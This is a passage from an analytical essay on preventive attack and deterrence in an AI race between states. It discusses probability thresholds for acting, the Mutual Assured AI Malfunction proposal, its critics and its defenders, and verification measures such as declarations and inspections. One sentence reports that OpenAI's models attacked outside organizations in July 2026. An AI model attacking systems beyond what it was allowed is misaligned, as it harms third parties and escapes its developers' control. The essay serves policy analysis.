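Even after the chip transfer, a government that started at 1% would be at 15%, while one that started at 50% would be at 95%. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect similar disagreements about the balance of power, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. They warn that two sides could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

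### How likely is likely enough?

An estimate of 14% doesn't tell a government what to do. That depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the probability of a program, F the cost of a false alarm (acting when there is no program) and M the cost of a miss (not acting when there is one). Waiting has an expected cost of p × M, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Acting is better when

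p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and in the example only the chip transfer would justify acting. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, the same as the analyst's starting estimate. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and the government should act even if the analyst looked for a chip transfer and found none.

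In this example, the three generic signs can change the decision only if a miss is between about six and nine times as bad as a false alarm. Below six, the signs are too weak to justify acting, and above nine, the government would have acted without them. A leader who thinks that a rival with superintelligence would rule the world forever might consider a miss hundreds of times as bad as a false alarm. That leader could sincerely cite chip orders as the reason for an attack, even though the leader's view of the stakes was enough to justify it without them.

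The rule is sound, but it is easy to misuse by counting only one catastrophe. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If attacking an innocent data center could start a nuclear war, F is also enormous, and the threshold may be near or above 50%.

An attack may also fail. If B is the loss that acting would prevent when the program is real, the threshold becomes F ÷ (F + B). For example, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm but an attack would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%.

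Each possible response has its own threshold. The costs below are again invented.

| Response | Cost if there is no program | Loss prevented if there is one | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the rival privately | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Tighten export controls | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Covertly sabotage a training run | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Destroy data centers with missiles | 300 | 60 | 83% |

A government that puts the probability at 14% should ask questions and keep watching. At 67%, it could justify tighter controls and perhaps sabotage, but not missile strikes. The argument that the danger is too great to wait for proof often justifies some response, but not every response.

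### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known proposal for acting on such readings, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, which should deter it from trying. Sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centers.

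The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. A missile attack is fairly hard to mistake for anything else, but under MAIM a government has to recognize a bid for AI dominance while the bid is still incomplete and may look like a successful cloud business. Hendrycks and colleagues see this difficulty and want states to get better at telling destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, partly so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services.

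Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could do this accurately and in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out Arnold's four objections:

- Governments would mostly watch compute, chips and data centers, which may be poor proxies for progress. New algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much, as DeepSeek's success suggested.
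- Progress could come in bursts that are over before anyone outside has understood them.
- The work is spread across many organizations. At least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models, and some of them work at several sites.
- Close observation takes espionage, which can itself cause a crisis. A spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its methods, and a state that expects sabotage has good reason to spread false information about how far it has got.

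In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. American officials begin sabotage, and China retaliates. In the worked example, bulk chip buying raised the estimate from 10% to 12%, so officials who attacked on that evidence would be acting almost entirely on what they already believed. In Arnold's example of a false negative, US agencies miss a powerful new model architecture, a mistake that counting chips more carefully would not prevent, and China reaches superintelligence first.

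The first two objections seem the most serious. Enough people could watch a dozen labs, but they could not identify an algorithm from a satellite image. Speed also affects the decision to act. If officials think the next report might come too late, they will treat waiting as riskier and lower their threshold for acting when their evidence is weakest. Arnold describes how this could reinforce itself, with each side considering an attack because it expects the other to attack.

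### Where to draw the line

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit that favors halting frontier AI development, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence. A red line must be one that a state has to cross to get what it wants, and rivals must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly.

Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. MIRI replies that this comes very late, leaving rivals little time to notice and respond. A developer could also approach the line by salami slicing, taking many small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. A company that only wants a better programming model will probably improve its ability to do AI research as well. Its data centers would also look the same from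 outside the day after it crossed the line.

MIRI also considers Hendrycks and colleagues' argument circular. They argue that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it. The state could instead threaten targets that are easier to see, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, but MIRI expects other states to resist this as blackmail.

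MIRI would instead set the threshold for a violation much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. Outsiders can observe both reasonably well, so this would solve much of the monitoring problem, and governments would no longer have to infer anyone's intentions. But it would also make ordinary commercial activity a violation, including that of every large cloud company, and governments would have to give up or delay many of AI's benefits.

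*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) explains that stability under MAIM also depends on security being strong enough to keep powerful models from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to look inside and carry out sabotage. A developer that reached the highest security level for good reasons could therefore make its rivals more nervous. The paper rates the risk of war under MAIM as high.

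### RAND on preventive attack

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) work through three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judge preventive war over AI to be unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. If so, a state that is behind should watch the leader's actions after a breakthrough as closely as its buildup beforehand.

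The risk of a preventive attack depends largely on what leaders believe about AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND's research finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and lasting gains for whoever gets it first. Each of these beliefs makes overlooking a real threat more harmful in leaders' eyes, and leaders can hold them all without any evidence about what the rival is doing.

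In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that a state might attack to stop progress it has only imagined. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. It is not clear that the US government, which now calls the whole field "Super Intelligence", is following this advice. Mueller also notes that the government has a small voice compared with companies that want to attract investors.

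Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM would make such fears worse. In his view, the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious moment to attack. Each side would study the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, and Mazarr and two RAND colleagues expect a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

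Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI progress and concentrate on making their own societies hard to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets to AGI first.

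Resilience makes a miss less harmful. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for acting is 10%. If better defenses reduce that ratio to four and a half, the threshold rises to 18%, and the three generic signs in the example are no longer enough to justify acting. The government can then wait for better evidence, even though it has learned nothing new about its rival.

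Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that nobody faces a sudden choice between attacking and submitting. That may happen, but a government that doubts it will find it hard to keep a promise not to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that preventive war is especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. A promise not to attack would therefore have to be paired with a promise from the leading state not to dominate.

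### The case for deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to Arnold, MIRI, the RAND researchers, and Wildeford and Delaney. They mainly argue that the critics blame MAIM for the dangers of a race to superintelligence. Even if nobody had proposed MAIM, rivals would still have poor information about each other, and breakthroughs could still come suddenly. Intelligence services already spy on foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them. A frightened state could strike without warning, and one with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. MAIM would add some structure by having states explain what alarms them and start with small responses.

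They also defend automated AI research as a red line. They say most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would be enough time to intervene. If that time turned out to be too short, states could use the same inspections and communication to enforce an earlier line.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the US power grid. Similarly, laws that require people to act "reasonably" affect behavior without defining every case. MAIM also does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because a developer that expects sabotage may be deterred whoever is responsible.

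Their most interesting argument for an analyst is that a threat can produce evidence of a rival's intentions. Suppose a state signals its concern, asks for transparency and begins with minor sabotage. A rival that refuses to talk, hardens its data centers and carries on has given up a lot to continue, which would amply confirm its hostile intentions. A rival that wanted only commercial growth would presumably prefer to allow inspections. On this view, MAIM can start without good information because its early steps would supply it. The demand for inspections would also give states a reason to develop verification tools that they would otherwise neglect.

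The first argument is convincing because critics have to compare MAIM with an unregulated race among frightened states rather than with peace. The point about ambiguity is also good, though it applies better to a cyberattack on a power grid, which everyone notices, than to a change in what a company's chips are doing.

The early steps would produce less evidence than they seem to. An innocent company whose training runs keep failing because of foreign sabotage would also harden its data centers, and its government would probably refuse inspections by the saboteur. If a state with a crash program would respond this way with probability 0.95 and one without with probability 0.75, the likelihood ratio is 1.27, and a 10% estimate that the state has a crash program rises to only 12%. Governments would learn much more from the early steps if an innocent state had an acceptable way to prove its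 innocence.

### Making innocent behavior look different

Most signs of an AI buildup are weak evidence of a secret program because an innocent state would show them too. Governments can't easily change how a secret program behaves, but they can agree on rules that make honest states behave differently from dishonest ones. Such rules make a sign more informative because it is less likely to appear when there is no secret program.

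**Declarations.** Daley examines an agreement under which states would declare large training runs and a joint secretariat would compare operators' records with chip inventories. A large unexplained training run is weak evidence of a crash program now because companies rarely explain their runs. Under an agreement, an honest state would have little reason to leave a run undeclared. If inspectors would find an undeclared run with probability 0.5 when there is a secret program and 0.02 when there isn't, the likelihood ratio is 25, and finding one would raise the estimated probability of a secret program from 10% to 74%.

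The agreement would not limit anyone's progress, so it is easier to accept than a cap. But Daley notes that it suits rivals who expect any lead to be small and temporary. A state that thinks it is about to win permanently has no reason to warn the others. Developers can also get new abilities from a finished model by giving it more computing time to reason, which might not count as a training run.

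**Inspections.** An inspector who checks a cluster's records could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how a company organizes its research. Honest states have good reasons to refuse, so refusal is weak evidence of guilt. Daley wants inspections to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state can check that inspectors learn whether it complied and very little else. If that worked, honest states would have less reason to refuse, and refusal would be stronger evidence of guilt.

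Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it a conjecture that this would work against a determined state. Better analysis may not help, because software that finds more violations in the records can also extract more secrets from them. States might then share less, which would leave more doubt and prompt demands for more access.

A direct line between governments is most useful after something alarming has happened. When OpenAI's models attacked outside organizations in July 2026, a foreign victim might reasonably have wondered whether the US government was behind it. US officials could have used a direct line to explain the accident and share technical evidence. A government with a secret program could lie, so its explanation is worth most when the other side can check it. Still, a direct line costs little and reveals few secrets,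 and both governments have reasons to want one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that its makers can't control, could create conditions for cooperation.

In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest keeping military AI visibly apart from civilian AI. Armed forces could run it on distinct hardware and isolated networks, or build in technical markers that commercial models lack. Vaynman and Volpe propose that an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies set the standards. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to profitable markets. If commercial data centers did only commercial work, moving chips from them to a sensitive site would be a much clearer sign, just as missile silos became a clearer sign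 once space rockets were launched from elsewhere.

Even if military sites are labeled, a state could keep its sensitive work in a commercial building and change the software when inspectors leave. Labeling a military site also makes it easier to attack. MAIM's supporters partly welcome that, since they want data centers built away from cities so that an attack would harm fewer civilians. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden the infrastructure. Dispersal might make a government less worried about being attacked, but it would also make its intentions harder for others to infer. Mueller observes that a state can't have both the most protection and the vulnerability that would most reassure others.

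| Measure | What would become more telling | What an honest state gives up | How a dishonest one might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A large undeclared training run | Early notice of its plans | Splitting a run or staying below the limit |
| Inspections | Refusing access | Some industrial and military secrets | Using a site nobody has found |
| Incident channels | An answer that fails a later check | A little secrecy and some embarrassment | Lying about what can't be checked |
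| Separate sites | Chips moving to a sensitive site | Flexibility and some protection | Doing sensitive work in a commercial building |

An incident channel is the easiest to start with, because it needs no new technology or access to anyone's computers. Declarations would probably reveal more about intentions, but only with enough inspection to catch false ones. Inspections would also have to work quickly, since finding a violation after the developer has trained and copied the model is too late to give warning. For the nuclear test ban, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing verification methods that a later treaty adopted. Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI, and suggests short rounds of testing that laboratories and chipmakers could begin before their governments agree on anything.
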